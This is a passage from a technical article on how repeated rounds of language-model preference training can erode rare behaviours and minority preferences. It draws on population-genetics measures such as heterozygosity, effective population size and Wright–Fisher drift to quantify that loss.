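# Preserving Minority Preferences and Rare Behaviours Through Repeated Rounds of Preference Training

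## How preference training is repeated, and what could be lost

Preference training is any training that makes a language model more likely to give the responses that people, or a grader standing in for them, prefer. It follows pretraining, which teaches the model to continue text by training it on very large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate example answers. Preference training uses comparisons in which somebody has marked one answer as better than another.

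Developers usually repeat preference training. In each round, they collect comparisons, update the model, and have the updated model write new answers for the next round. Because the model learns partly from text that an earlier version wrote, a value or habit that is rare in one round may become rarer in the next and eventually disappear. Small animal populations lose rare gene variants in a similar way, and conservation geneticists have tools for measuring and slowing the loss. It is unsettled how closely language models resemble such populations, and therefore which of these tools would be useful for them.

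### One round

A round starts with prompts, the questions and instructions that users type. For each prompt, the current model writes two or more responses. These can differ because the model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words. A person or another model then picks the best response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a score. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a number r, so that differences between the numbers match the judges' choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state for two responses A and B as

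$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. A response whose reward is one point higher is chosen in about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two points higher in about 88%. However, a single r is fitted for all judges. Suppose 70% of judges always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. The fitted reward for A is then 0.85 points higher than for B, the same as if every judge chose A 70% of the time. Pairwise choices pooled in this way therefore cannot show whether judges disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

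Next comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Pushed far enough, this rewards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a charge for moving away from an earlier model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

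Here π is the model in training, x is a prompt and y is a response. The reference model, π_ref, is the earlier model. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets its weight in the objective. The weighted term is called the KL penalty. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Two responses with equal reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model, while a response with lower reward loses probability relative to one with higher reward, but does not reach zero. Training on finite data only approximates this solution.

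Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. Let h(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), which measures how much likelier a response is now than under the reference model. DPO then minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function that also appears in the Bradley–Terry formula. In words, training widens the gap between the two responses relative to the gap in the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's built-in penalty holds only at the optimum and not on the way there, which makes the method easier to overfit.

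A simpler method, rejection sampling, is often used alongside both. The model generates K responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and SFT trains the model on the highest-scoring one, leaving the other K − 1 out of the training text.

### How developers chain the rounds

The best-documented early example of repeated preference training is Meta's. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive chat versions, RLHF-V1 to V5, trained as batches of human comparisons came in. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, and V3 was trained only on samples from V2. The models kept improving overall, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then mixed in top-scoring samples from all earlier versions and reports, without figures, that this solved the problem. The evidence is thin, since staff noticed the decline by reading outputs. Nobody had set out to remove rhyme,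 and Meta discusses the loss as forgetting. Rhymed verse may have been scarce among V2's samples, or the reward model may have scored it low, but the paper does not establish which.

A year later, there were more rounds of training, and models wrote more of the text used in them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with an SFT stage followed by DPO. For the SFT data, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the latest model, usually the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the previous round, and kept the response the reward model scored highest. Models wrote most of the training data in these rounds. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) puts the synthetic share above 98% in documented alignment pipelines.

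Newer recipes also repeat training stages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, reinforcement learning, a fresh SFT stage on the best outputs of the reinforcement-learned model, and reinforcement learning again. Much of the reward in such recipes comes from problems with checkable answers, so R1 is an example of repeated training more than of preference training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a closer example, an open-weight model that anyone may download. Beam's developers trained an "alignment teacher" on demonstrations that often came from older Beam checkpoints, then applied reinforcement learning, partly against a judge model that they calibrated to human ratings. A final student model learned from the probabilities of this teacher and of a second one specialised in coding and reasoning, with no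 outside reward at that stage, so the released weights are the product of several generations of model-written text.

What passes from one round to the next varies a good deal between these pipelines, and the differences matter for what can disappear.

A new round of training can start from the previous round's weights, but it doesn't have to. Meta started each new RLHF version of Llama 2 from the base model, so the versions were linked mainly through text and ratings. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) lists three options: restarting from the SFT model, continuing from the last round's model, or starting somewhere between the two. According to the paper, continuing is risky because the model's outputs may already have lost their variety and a bad habit from an early round may be hard to unlearn. Developers can also return to an earlier round's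 weights. In *ABot-ER* (2026), a six-round project on reasoning for robots that was not preference training, the sixth round's development runs resumed from the fourth round's weights, skipping the fifth's.

Each round passes text to the next through sampling, and the sampling settings filter out some of that text. In each round, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) draws five responses per prompt from the previous round's model, using nucleus sampling at 0.95. This setting limits each next word to the most likely options that together hold 95% of the probability, so the rarest continuations are never judged. The method also reuses at most 30% of the last round's comparison pairs and 15% of those from the round before, so the share of older data falls quickly.

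The reference model can stay fixed or change between rounds. In Llama 2's training, the penalty measured distance from the original policy. In Wolf and colleagues' interpolation scheme, it measures distance from the model at the start of the current round, so small changes can add up to a large one over many rounds without the penalty ever growing large.

Between rounds, developers usually carry over a reward model's training data rather than the model itself. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the comparisons available at the time, but used only the latest batches to train the language model with direct preference optimization (DPO). Wolf and colleagues compared such choices over four rounds of training a small, 410-million-parameter model, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Pooling all past comparisons gave by far the best scores from the simulated raters,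 and for most methods the gains faded after the third round. The scores measured quality as judged by a single model, so they don't show what happened to the variety of answers.

Finally, the raters may be models rather than people. Among open preference datasets, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture use GPT-4-class models as judges, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use humans, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). This literature survey also lists preferences that raters and reward models share, including those for lists, bold text and emojis. Using the same judge in every round pushes the model in the same direction each time. Human standards can shift, though. Reflection AI collected new ratings on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks and found that raters cared most about thorough coverage while the model was weak, and gave more weight to focus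 as it improved.

### Rare behaviours, minority preferences and four degrees of loss

Repeated preference training can erode both rare behaviours, which appear in a small share of a model's outputs, and minority preferences, which a small share of people hold. These are different because a model may rarely do something that most people want, or often act on a preference that few people hold.

Beam's training offers examples of both a rare behaviour and a minority preference. Early in training, the model rarely abstained when it could not answer a factual question. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so the developers first added SFT examples, two thirds of them abstentions, and then rewarded abstaining more than answering wrongly. Abstaining was rare, but wanting a model to do it is hardly a minority preference. Minority preferences could be lost in the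 ratings. Five annotators labelled each pair of responses, and the final label was the mean of the three labels that agreed most. This presumably guards against careless raters, but the data does not distinguish them from raters who disagree with the majority. If two of the five share a different idea of a good answer, their view is dropped before any model trains on it.

"Loss" is also a loose word, and it covers at least four conditions:

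1. Decline: the behaviour or view has a smaller share of the outputs than before.
2. Under-representation: its share is below the share of people who want it.
3. Absence from ordinary samples: it does not appear when users ask the question in the normal way.
4. Absence on request: the model fails to produce it even when a user asks for it by name.

Suppose 20% of users hold a view that the rest reject. If the view appeared in 30% of the model's answers before a round of training and 24% afterwards, it has declined but is not under-represented. At 8%, it is under-represented. If it appears in one answer in a thousand, a batch of a hundred answers will miss it about nine times in ten, so absence from ordinary samples always depends on how many samples somebody drew. Absence on request begins when a user asks for the best case for the view and gets a refusal, a caricature, or the majority's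 answer.

These conditions can occur in a different order. A model may under-represent a group from the start, without any round of training having caused it. A view that has disappeared from ordinary samples may still appear when a user asks for it, but that only helps users who know to ask. Llama 2's trouble with rhyme was a mild case of absence on request, since its lines got worse when people asked for poems, and training on samples from earlier rounds was enough to reverse it.

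### The comparison with genetics

Geneticists call the different forms of a gene alleles. The counterpart in a model is a variant, which is one of the alternative answers, values or behaviours the model can show in a given kind of situation. Three forces change how common a variant is.

Drift is change by chance. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, a 2007 review, illustrates it with a bag of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, repeating this until there are enough notes to fill a new bag with balls of the noted colours. They then do the same with the new bag. This procedure is the Wright–Fisher model. No colour has an advantage, and each colour's expected share stays the same, but the actual shares change randomly, and a colour that is never drawn from one bag is missing from all later ones. If no balls are added from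 outside, one colour eventually fills the bag. For a language model, the bag is the sample of text it learns from in each round.

Selection is change in a particular direction, as when somebody picks the balls by colour. In preference training, selection comes from the reward or the filter. Migration adds balls from another bag, which corresponds to adding fresh human data, meaning text or preferences that people supply from outside the chain of models.

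Running the same chain ten times from the same starting point can distinguish drift from selection, because drift will remove different variants in different runs while selection will remove the same ones. Larger samples slow drift, but they do not protect a variant that the reward disfavours.

Language researchers were the first to compare genetic drift with iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from people who themselves learned it by observation. The *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change* (2005) showed that the random part of change in one speaker's grammar follows the same equation as allele frequencies in a large population. Reali and Griffiths also compared words to alleles in *Words as alleles* (2009). In *Neutral evolution*, Blythe (2011) proposed change without selection as the null model for language, to be ruled out before claiming that speakers favour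 a form. Crutchfield and Whalen's *Structural Drift* (2010) extended drift to chains of learners that each infer a pattern from the previous learner's output, as in the game of Telephone.

Machine learning researchers took up the comparison with population genetics when studying model collapse, the decay of models trained on their own output. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, related the narrowing of language models to Wright–Fisher drift, but found that the decay of their image models looked more like selection, because the images' average features moved steadily in one direction. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separated drift and selection mathematically for simple models that predict each word from the few before it. Gilestro, a biologist, listed correspondences between the two fields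 and tested some of them on simulations, small networks and merged language models.

Other work from 2026 applies the selection half to reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* both use the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait to how strongly it covaries with reward. Reflection AI used a related equation to forecast which behaviours training would amplify.

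The evidence for drift and the evidence on preference training come mostly from different experiments. Riis resampled text with no raters in the loop, and explicitly does not claim that modern language models follow the same dynamics. Gilestro's language models learned skills and merged their weights, and a program checked their answers. Unlike refilling a bag, a round of preference training that continues from existing weights adjusts probabilities that are already there, so a variant missing from one round's samples may keep much of its share. In Reflection AI's equation, a behaviour with no reward advantage stays at its starting frequency, but the equation describes the expected change and has no term for chance, so it cannot rule out drift. The direct test would be to repeat a preference-training chain many times from one starting model and track variants that receive equal reward.

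## Measuring lost variety with the tools of conservation genetics

Whether a chain of training rounds appears to have lost variety depends partly on how one measures it. Conservation geneticists mostly use two measures, the chance that two gene copies differ and the number of different alleles, which can give very different results for the same population. The same calculations are easy to apply to language models, but deciding what to count is harder because free text is not already divided into variants.

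### Heterozygosity and variant count

Suppose a model answers one kind of question in k different ways, with shares p₁ to p_k that add up to 1. Heterozygosity is the probability that two random draws show different variants:

$$H = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2$$

For a model, H is the probability that two answers to the same question differ in kind. Linguists call H the Gini–Simpson index. When H is calculated from a sample of n answers, it averages 1 − 1/n times its true value, so dividing by 1 − 1/n removes the bias, whatever the share of each kind of answer.

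The variant count, the number of different variants present, has no such simple correction. Larger samples turn up more rare variants, so a model that has answered 500 times will look more varied than one that has answered 50 times. Rarefaction puts both on the same footing by estimating how many variants a smaller sample of fixed size would contain. If variant i appears nᵢ times among N answers, a random subsample of m answers contains on average

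$$A(m) = \sum_i \left[1 - \binom{N-n_i}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}\right]$$

variants. Each term is the chance that variant i appears at least once in the subsample. Geneticists call the result allelic richness and usually set m to the size of their smallest sample. The values are therefore comparable only within one dataset, as *Effects of Historical Isolation and Current River Fragmentation*, a study of freshwater fish, points out.

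The same problem arises with text. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a raw measure of word variety depended on how much text each run had produced. Redrawing samples of a fixed number of words greatly weakened this dependence. However, the samples came only from each run's 200 most common words, so rarer words could not appear.

Even equal samples can mislead. A given number of answers may capture nearly everything a narrow model produces and miss a long tail in a broad one, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, therefore compare models at equal coverage, the estimated share of a model's output that belongs to variants already seen:

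$$V = 1 - \frac{(n-1)\,f_1^2}{n\,\big(2f_2 + (n-1)\,f_1\big)}$$

f₁ is the number of variants seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. In a sample of 100 answers with four variants seen once and three seen twice, V is about 96%.

### What one round of sampling removes

Suppose the next generation consists of n random draws from the current one. A variant with share p is missing from it with probability

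$$(1-p)^n$$

and the expected heterozygosity is

$$\mathbb{E}[H'] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)H$$

To see why, we can pick two members of the new generation at random, putting the first back before picking the second. With probability 1/n they are the same member and cannot differ. Otherwise they came from two separate draws from the old generation, which differ with probability H. Geneticists write 2N in place of n because each of N animals carries two copies of a gene.

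In a model with twelve variants, two with a share of 45% each and ten with 1% each, H is 1 − (2 × 0.45² + 10 × 0.01²) = 0.594. A sample of 50 answers misses each rare variant with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so on average it misses about six of the ten. Expected heterozygosity falls by only 2%, to 0.582.

Heterozygosity hardly changes because the surviving rare variants make up the share of the missing ones. In a sample of 50, any rare variant that appears makes up at least 2% of the sample, twice its former share, and the rare variants together still make up 10% on average. If all ten disappeared and the two common variants split the output evenly, heterozygosity would still be 0.5, or 84% of its starting value, even though only 2 of the 12 variants were left.

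For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), so the chance of missing the variant depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of copies in the sample. With three expected copies, that chance is about 5%. Gilestro similarly concludes that, in chains of models, the number of real examples of a rare skill that reach each generation protects it, and the amount of other training data makes no difference.

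These formulas describe the training sample, and they apply to the next model only if it learns from nothing else and copies the sample exactly. If the model continues from earlier weights, (1 − p)ⁿ is better read as the chance that a round of training includes no examples of the variant.

### Effective number and uneven contributions

Training data rarely comes from its contributors in equal amounts. The effective number is the size of an idealised, evenly contributing sample that would drift as fast as the real one. If contributor i supplies a share wᵢ of the data, it is

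$$N_e = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen items come from the same contributor. If m contributors each supplied an equal share, that chance would be 1/m, so N_e is the number of equal contributors that would give the same chance.

If five of 40 raters supply half the labels in equal parts and the other 35 split the rest equally, the five supply 10% each and the others about 1.43% each. The squares of all 40 shares add up to 0.050 + 0.00714 = 0.0571, so the effective number of raters is 1/0.0571, or about 17.5.

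Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, derived a matching formula for ideas that people copy from role models. In a population of constant size, it is N_e = (N − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance in how many learners copy each person. If 40 learners each copied one of the 40 raters, choosing them in proportion to how many labels each rater gave, σ² would be 2.23 and N_e would again be 17.5. The paper also stresses that each trait has its own N_e, which depends on how people pass the trait on. A pool of raters that is broad for general chat can be very narrow for poetry if only two or three people take the poetry prompts.

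The figure of 17.5 measures how much the balance of opinion in the labels varies by chance. Suppose 5% of the public hold some preference. Their share of the labels would typically differ from 5% by about 3.4 percentage points with 40 raters contributing equally, and by about 5.2 points with this uneven pool. But the chance that nobody in the pool holds the preference depends on the actual number of raters, so it is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. Using 17.5 as the exponent would wrongly give 41%. The effective number also doesn't account for selection. A rule that discards outlying ratings, like the one in Beam's training, removes minority views even when all raters contribute equally.

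### Why effective size predicts heterozygosity but not variants

Allendorf (1986), in *Genetic drift and the loss of alleles versus heterozygosity*, found that short bottlenecks, brief periods in which a population is very small, had little effect on heterozygosity but severely reduced the number of alleles. In an extreme case from NIMBioS's *Population Bottlenecks*, a teaching module based on that work, a population that shrinks to two animals for one generation keeps 75% of its heterozygosity on average. If it started with five or more equally common alleles, it keeps less than half of its allelic diversity, which Allendorf defined as the number of remaining alleles minus one, divided by the original number minus one.

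Assuming that all alleles are equally common is convenient but unrealistic. In *Considerations on the Conservation of Alleles and of Genic Heterozygosity*, Fuerst and Maruyama (1986) drew on calculations they had published the previous year, which started from a more natural distribution of many very rare alleles and a few very common ones. Most of the rare alleles disappeared in the first few generations, while heterozygosity fell much more slowly.

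They also found that small populations taken from the same source end up genetically similar, because they all lose the rare alleles and keep the common ones. This makes it harder to tell drift from selection by repeating a training chain. A variant with a share of 0.1% is missing from 95% of samples of 50, so drift alone could remove it from nearly every chain. Losing a variant from all ten chains points to selection only if (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a sample of n misses a variant with share p, is low enough to make so many losses unlikely.

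*What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* (Allendorf, Hössjer and Ryman, 2024) explains why no single effective size can predict both heterozygosity and the number of surviving alleles. Heterozygosity depends on how unevenly parents contribute to the next generation, which effective size accounts for. The number of surviving alleles also depends on the census size (the number of individuals) and on how common each allele was.

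Their clearest example is a forest of 500 pines in which loggers leave one tree standing. Pollen from the whole former forest has fertilised the tree's 5,000 seeds. Because every seed has the same mother, the effective size is only about 4, and the new forest should have about 12.5% less heterozygosity than the old one. But the pollen carries nearly all of the old forest's alleles, so hardly any disappear.

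A fine-tuning set can have the same structure. Suppose half of the set is copies of one answer and the other half is 5,000 different answers. The effective number is about 4, and expected heterozygosity falls by a quarter. But 5,000 independent answers are almost certain to include every variant with a share of 1%. The set's main fault is that one answer is far too common, but an auditor who saw only the effective number would judge the set dangerously narrow.

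Heterozygosity can also understate the loss of alleles. Allendorf and colleagues calculate that the fall in Baltic herring from about 31 billion to 9 billion fish would eventually reduce heterozygosity only from 0.997 to 0.989, while the expected number of alleles at a gene would drop from about 5,500 to 1,700. These figures assume that mutation and drift have reached a balance, which would take around 10 million generations, so the loss so far is probably smaller. An experiment they cite provides better evidence. England and colleagues put fruit flies through either a brief, severe bottleneck or a long, mild one, both with an effective size of 100 over 57 generations. Heterozygosity fell by similar amounts, but the flies from the severe bottleneck kept fewer alleles.

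Rare alleles matter because losing them limits how far a population can adapt later. Allendorf and colleagues imagine a bird population with an allele for unusual flight endurance at a frequency of 1%. The allele makes almost no difference to the first generations after release into the wild, but it could spread over many generations if drift has not removed it first. Beam's developers faced a similar limit with abstention.

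Hoban, Forester and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped develop an official biodiversity indicator based on an effective size above 500, agree in *Ne Does Not Provide Sufficient Information on Allelic Variation* that effective size does not predict changes in the number of alleles. They recommend reporting large falls in census size alongside it. They also warn that DNA samples from a few tens of individuals miss rare alleles, so past studies may have greatly underestimated losses. *Allele Frequency Spectra as a General Tool for Modeling Genetic Diversity* (Hössjer, Laikre and Ryman, 2026) provides the mathematics for better forecasts. Forecasting heterozygosity requires only its previous value and the effective size, but forecasting the number of alleles requires the frequency of every allele.

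Recent case studies show the same pattern. *Detection of Genetic Patterns in Endangered Marine Species* (Cossu, Mura and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 years of a limpet population with an effective size of 500. The population lost about 18% of its alleles but kept 99% of its expected heterozygosity. *Minimising Risks of Reduced Genetic Diversity in Marine Restoration* reports that in kelp hatcheries, heterozygosity changed little between wild donors and their offspring, while allelic richness declined substantially.

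### Variation between groups

A model may answer differently depending on who is asking, and a developer may maintain several models. F_ST measures how much of the total variation lies between such groups:

$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_S}{H_T}$$

H_T is the heterozygosity of all the answers pooled, and H_S is the average heterozygosity within the groups. Suppose a model gives answer A to 90% of users in one region and 10% in another, and answer B otherwise. Then H_S is 0.18, H_T is 0.5 and F_ST is 0.64. If training leads the model to give A half the time in both regions, F_ST drops to zero while H_T stays at 0.5. H_T alone would not show that users in each region now get their region's usual answer half the time, down from 90%.

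F_ST is also useful for comparing repeated training chains. If many chains start from the same model and each draws n answers, drift raises the expected F_ST from zero to about 1/n after one round. Selection towards the same answer in every chain changes the pooled shares but does not by itself make the chains diverge.

F_ST understates how much groups differ when each group is very varied. Two models that each have ten equally common answers, none of them shared, have an F_ST of only 0.05, because H_S is already 0.9 and H_T cannot exceed 0.95. Hedrick's G′_ST corrects for this by dividing F_ST by its largest possible value at that level of H_S, and equals 1 in this case. Cossu and colleagues report both kinds of measure for their limpets.

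### What counts as one variant

All these formulas need a list of variants. Geneticists also have some choice about what to count as a variant. A single position in the DNA usually has only two alleles, while a stretch of a thousand positions can have many, and Allendorf and colleagues suggest counting the different versions of such stretches. But once they have chosen a stretch, two copies either match or they don't, whereas two paragraphs of text can agree on one point, differ on another and share no wording. Gilestro therefore calls the unit of inheritance in models a convention, "a way of answering a class of questions".

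The strictest definition counts answers as the same only if they match exactly. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", then merged plurals and spelling variants. This makes counting easy and repeatable, and it reduces the effect of writing style. In a pilot, a measure of distance between free-form answers ranked one model as the clearest outlier, mostly because of its wordiness and formatting, but the same model was among the more conventional when answers were limited to one word. The limit can also change which answer is most common. When the models were asked for a painter, the most common answer was Picasso with the limit and van Gogh without it. One-word answers also cannot represent a moral view that needs a sentence of explanation.

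For longer text, researchers often turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other, then group nearby embeddings into clusters. The number of clusters depends heavily on the method. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods to 2,150 metaphors about time. One found 42 or 44 clusters, depending on how much of the embedding it used, another found 5, and the third suggested 4. An earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues had described the responses to this prompt as forming two clusters.

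Embeddings also place some opposing claims close together. Wright and colleagues report a similarity of 0.94, out of a maximum of 1, between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and its negation. This is a serious flaw for studying values, where one needs to separate "it is acceptable" from "it is not acceptable".

They instead had a language model break responses into single claims, and grouped two claims only if a model trained to recognise implication judged that each implied the other. These groups scored 4.17 on a five-point scale for how well their claims belonged together, compared with 3.48 for clusters based on embeddings. The stricter rule also left out more claims. About 14% of the ungrouped claims that were checked belonged in an existing group, compared with 0.4% for the embedding method. Wrongly ungrouped claims inflate the variant count and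 lower the coverage estimate, because both depend on variants seen only once.

Researchers who have a model label the content directly must also choose what to count. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to record what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. Counting every comparison, they found the equivalent of 6.23 equally common ideas. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the figure was 1.86, because much of the variety came from answers that offered several options. Whether such answers preserve a rare variant depends on what users need, which the formula does not measure.

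The choice of grouping can hide a loss completely. Take the twelve-variant model again:

- If the clustering assigns each rare variant to one of the two common ones, five to each, it finds two variants at 50% both before and after all ten disappear.
- If it splits each common variant into nine paraphrases of 5% each, it finds 28 variants and a heterozygosity of 0.954. Losing all ten rare variants then leaves 99% of the heterozygosity instead of 84%.

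Measures from genetics therefore transfer most safely when people can list the variants before training starts, such as whether a model abstains or which of several known positions it takes. For open-ended text, comparing rounds means little unless every round uses the same rule for grouping responses, and even then someone has to read the responses to check that the rule separates the views in question.

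### Scores that mostly follow common variants

*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes several families of measures, including simple counts, entropy and average distances between texts. Hill numbers show how counts, entropy and heterozygosity are related. The Hill number of order q is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0, the Hill number is the variant count. As q approaches 1, it approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy, where the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. At q = 2, it is 1/(1 − H), where H is heterozygosity, so the two measures carry the same information. Each Hill number is the number of equally common variants that would give the same score, and a higher q gives more weight to common variants. For the twelve-variant model, the three values are 12, 3.25 and 2.46.

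Entropy is therefore more sensitive to rare variants than heterozygosity is, but each rare variant still has little effect on it. Losing one of the ten rare variants lowers entropy by about 4%, and changes among the common variants can easily outweigh that. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), pooling the output of several models added a few rare grammatical constructions but also amplified the ones that all the models used often, and the pooled output had lower entropy than the most varied single model.

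Self-similarity scores average the similarity of all pairs of responses, measured by shared wording or by embeddings. If two responses scored 1 for the same variant and 0 otherwise, the average would equal 1 − H. A variant with a 1% share appears in only about 2% of pairs, so its disappearance barely changes the score. Real similarity scores are also harder to interpret because answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when they say different things. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

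Pass@k, a common score for mathematics and coding, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a share s of a model's answers are correct, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. It depends only on s, so a model that uses ten methods scores the same as one that uses a single method and succeeds equally often. If the two common variants in the example are correct and the ten rare ones are wrong, pass@1 rises from 90% to 100% when the rare ones vanish. Pass@k can detect a rare variant when that variant is the only route to a correct answer and k is large. If the variant makes up 1% of answers, pass@100 is about 63%.

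### New variants in place of old ones

The variant count has the opposite weakness. It gives rare variants full weight, but it gives the same weight to nonsense. Suppose training removes all ten rare variants from the example and the model produces ten new ones instead, each with a share of 1%:

| Measure | Start | Ten rare variants lost | Ten lost, ten new ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant count | 12 | 2 | 12 |
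| Exponential of entropy | 3.25 | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| Heterozygosity | 0.594 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| Original variants still present | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Every measure that uses only the shares returns to its starting value. Geneticists can often ignore this problem over short periods because new mutations are rare; the herring calculation assumes one mutation per ten million gene copies per generation. But a language model can produce a new string in any answer, especially when the sampling settings allow unlikely words.

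This happens in practice. Phi-4 had the most unusual answers in Parikh's census, and 32% of its answers were given by no other model. In a hand-checked sample of 22 such answers, 15 were valid, and most of the others did not belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained a character-by-character model on its own output and found that the model misspelled most rare words in the first generation. A count of different strings would have included the misspellings. The paper instead tracked the number of original rare words that survived, which fell to 4% of its starting value by the sixth generation.

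A fixed list of starting variants solves the problem of false variety, but checking the list still takes large samples. If a variant does not appear in n answers, its share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Parikh asked each model each question eight times, which suits a study of the most common answers but would miss a variant with a 1% share 92% of the time. Ruling out a 1% share takes about 300 answers to the same question.

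## Theory of loss by chance

Each round starts from what the last one left, so the chance of losing a variant over several rounds depends on more than the chance that one sample misses it. The Wright–Fisher process, the repeated refilling of a bag with coloured balls, models how the risk builds up. It includes no raters or reward, so it predicts the losses that would happen even if every answer were equally good.

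### The process, round by round

Suppose a variant has share p_t of the model's answers at the start of round t. A round then has three steps:

1. The model writes n answers independently, and K of them show the variant. On average, K is n · p_t.
2. A new model learns from these n answers and from nothing else.
3. The new model shows the variant with share K/n, and the next round starts from that share.

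Simple models behave as the third step assumes. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a next-word predictor with separate weights for every context. The weights that minimise the usual training loss reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. Each context then has its own Wright–Fisher process, where n is the number of examples of that context, not the size of the whole training set.

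The expected share never changes, since the average of K/n is p_t. But chains that start from the same model move apart. After t rounds, the variance of the share across chains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_t) = p_0(1-p_0)\left[1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t\right]$$

and expected heterozygosity has fallen to (1 − 1/n)ᵗ of its starting value. A variant that is missing from one sample is gone for good.

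A variant with a 1% share appears three times on average in a sample of 300. If the first sample happens to contain only one copy, the share falls to a third of a percent, and nothing pulls it back towards 1%. The next sample is then expected to contain one copy and has a 37% chance of containing none.

The average share can stay constant while most chains lose the variant, because it becomes more common in the few chains that keep it. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, give an extreme example in which each round re-estimates the spread of a bell curve from 100 samples of the previous curve. After 500 rounds, more than 70% of 10,000 runs had a variance below a twentieth of the true one, yet the average squared error was above 12,000 because the variance had become extremely large in a few runs. They argue that the typical run matters more than the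 average, since a developer of large models can usually afford only one run.

### Replacing only part of the text

Developers often keep some older text between rounds. Riis models this with a corpus of M words in which each generation keeps a random part and the model rewrites a fraction α. The expected share μ of any group of words is still constant, and for a large corpus the variance added per generation is about

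$$\frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)\,\mu(1-\mu)}{M}$$

Replacing a quarter of the text therefore causes 44% as much drift as replacing all of it, the same reduction as making the corpus 2.3 times as large.

A word that fills k of the M positions eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M and takes over the whole corpus with probability k/M, regardless of the fraction replaced. This is because the process stops only when the word's share reaches zero or one, and the expected share at that point is still k/M.

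Riis ran this recursion on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, about four million words, with a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After 12 generations of full replacement, the corpus kept 47% of its original vocabulary but only 21% of its distinct three-word sequences. Replacing only a quarter of the corpus each generation kept 86% of the vocabulary and 72% of the sequences. Phrases are lost more easily than their words because every word has to survive and the model has to write them in the same order again.

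A second theorem concerns which text enters the corpus. Riis calls publication descriptive when models that look several words ahead publish whatever they generate. In any stable state, a model with a short memory could then have produced everything in the corpus, so looking ahead brings no benefit. Publication is normative when it rewards quality, correctness or novelty. If the standard requires structure that a short-memory model cannot produce, some of that structure persists. The proof applies to gradual rules, under which text that narrowly misses the standard keeps some weight. It also assumes an infinitely large corpus, so it does not cover losses by chance.

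Picking the best of several responses is closer to normative publication. Rare variants can still be lost, because this method protects only the structure that the standard rewards. In Riis's Doyle experiment, a filter favoured words that let the text continue for several more steps without reaching an unfamiliar context. The model could use its full memory for longer, but its text became more repetitive.

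### Total collapse and growing samples

Seddik and colleagues prove that total collapse, in which one variant fills the whole output, is certain when each model learns only from the previous one. The expected number of rounds T satisfies

$$1 + \frac{H_0}{1-1/k}\,(n-1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[T] \;\le\; 1 + H_0\, n(n-1)$$

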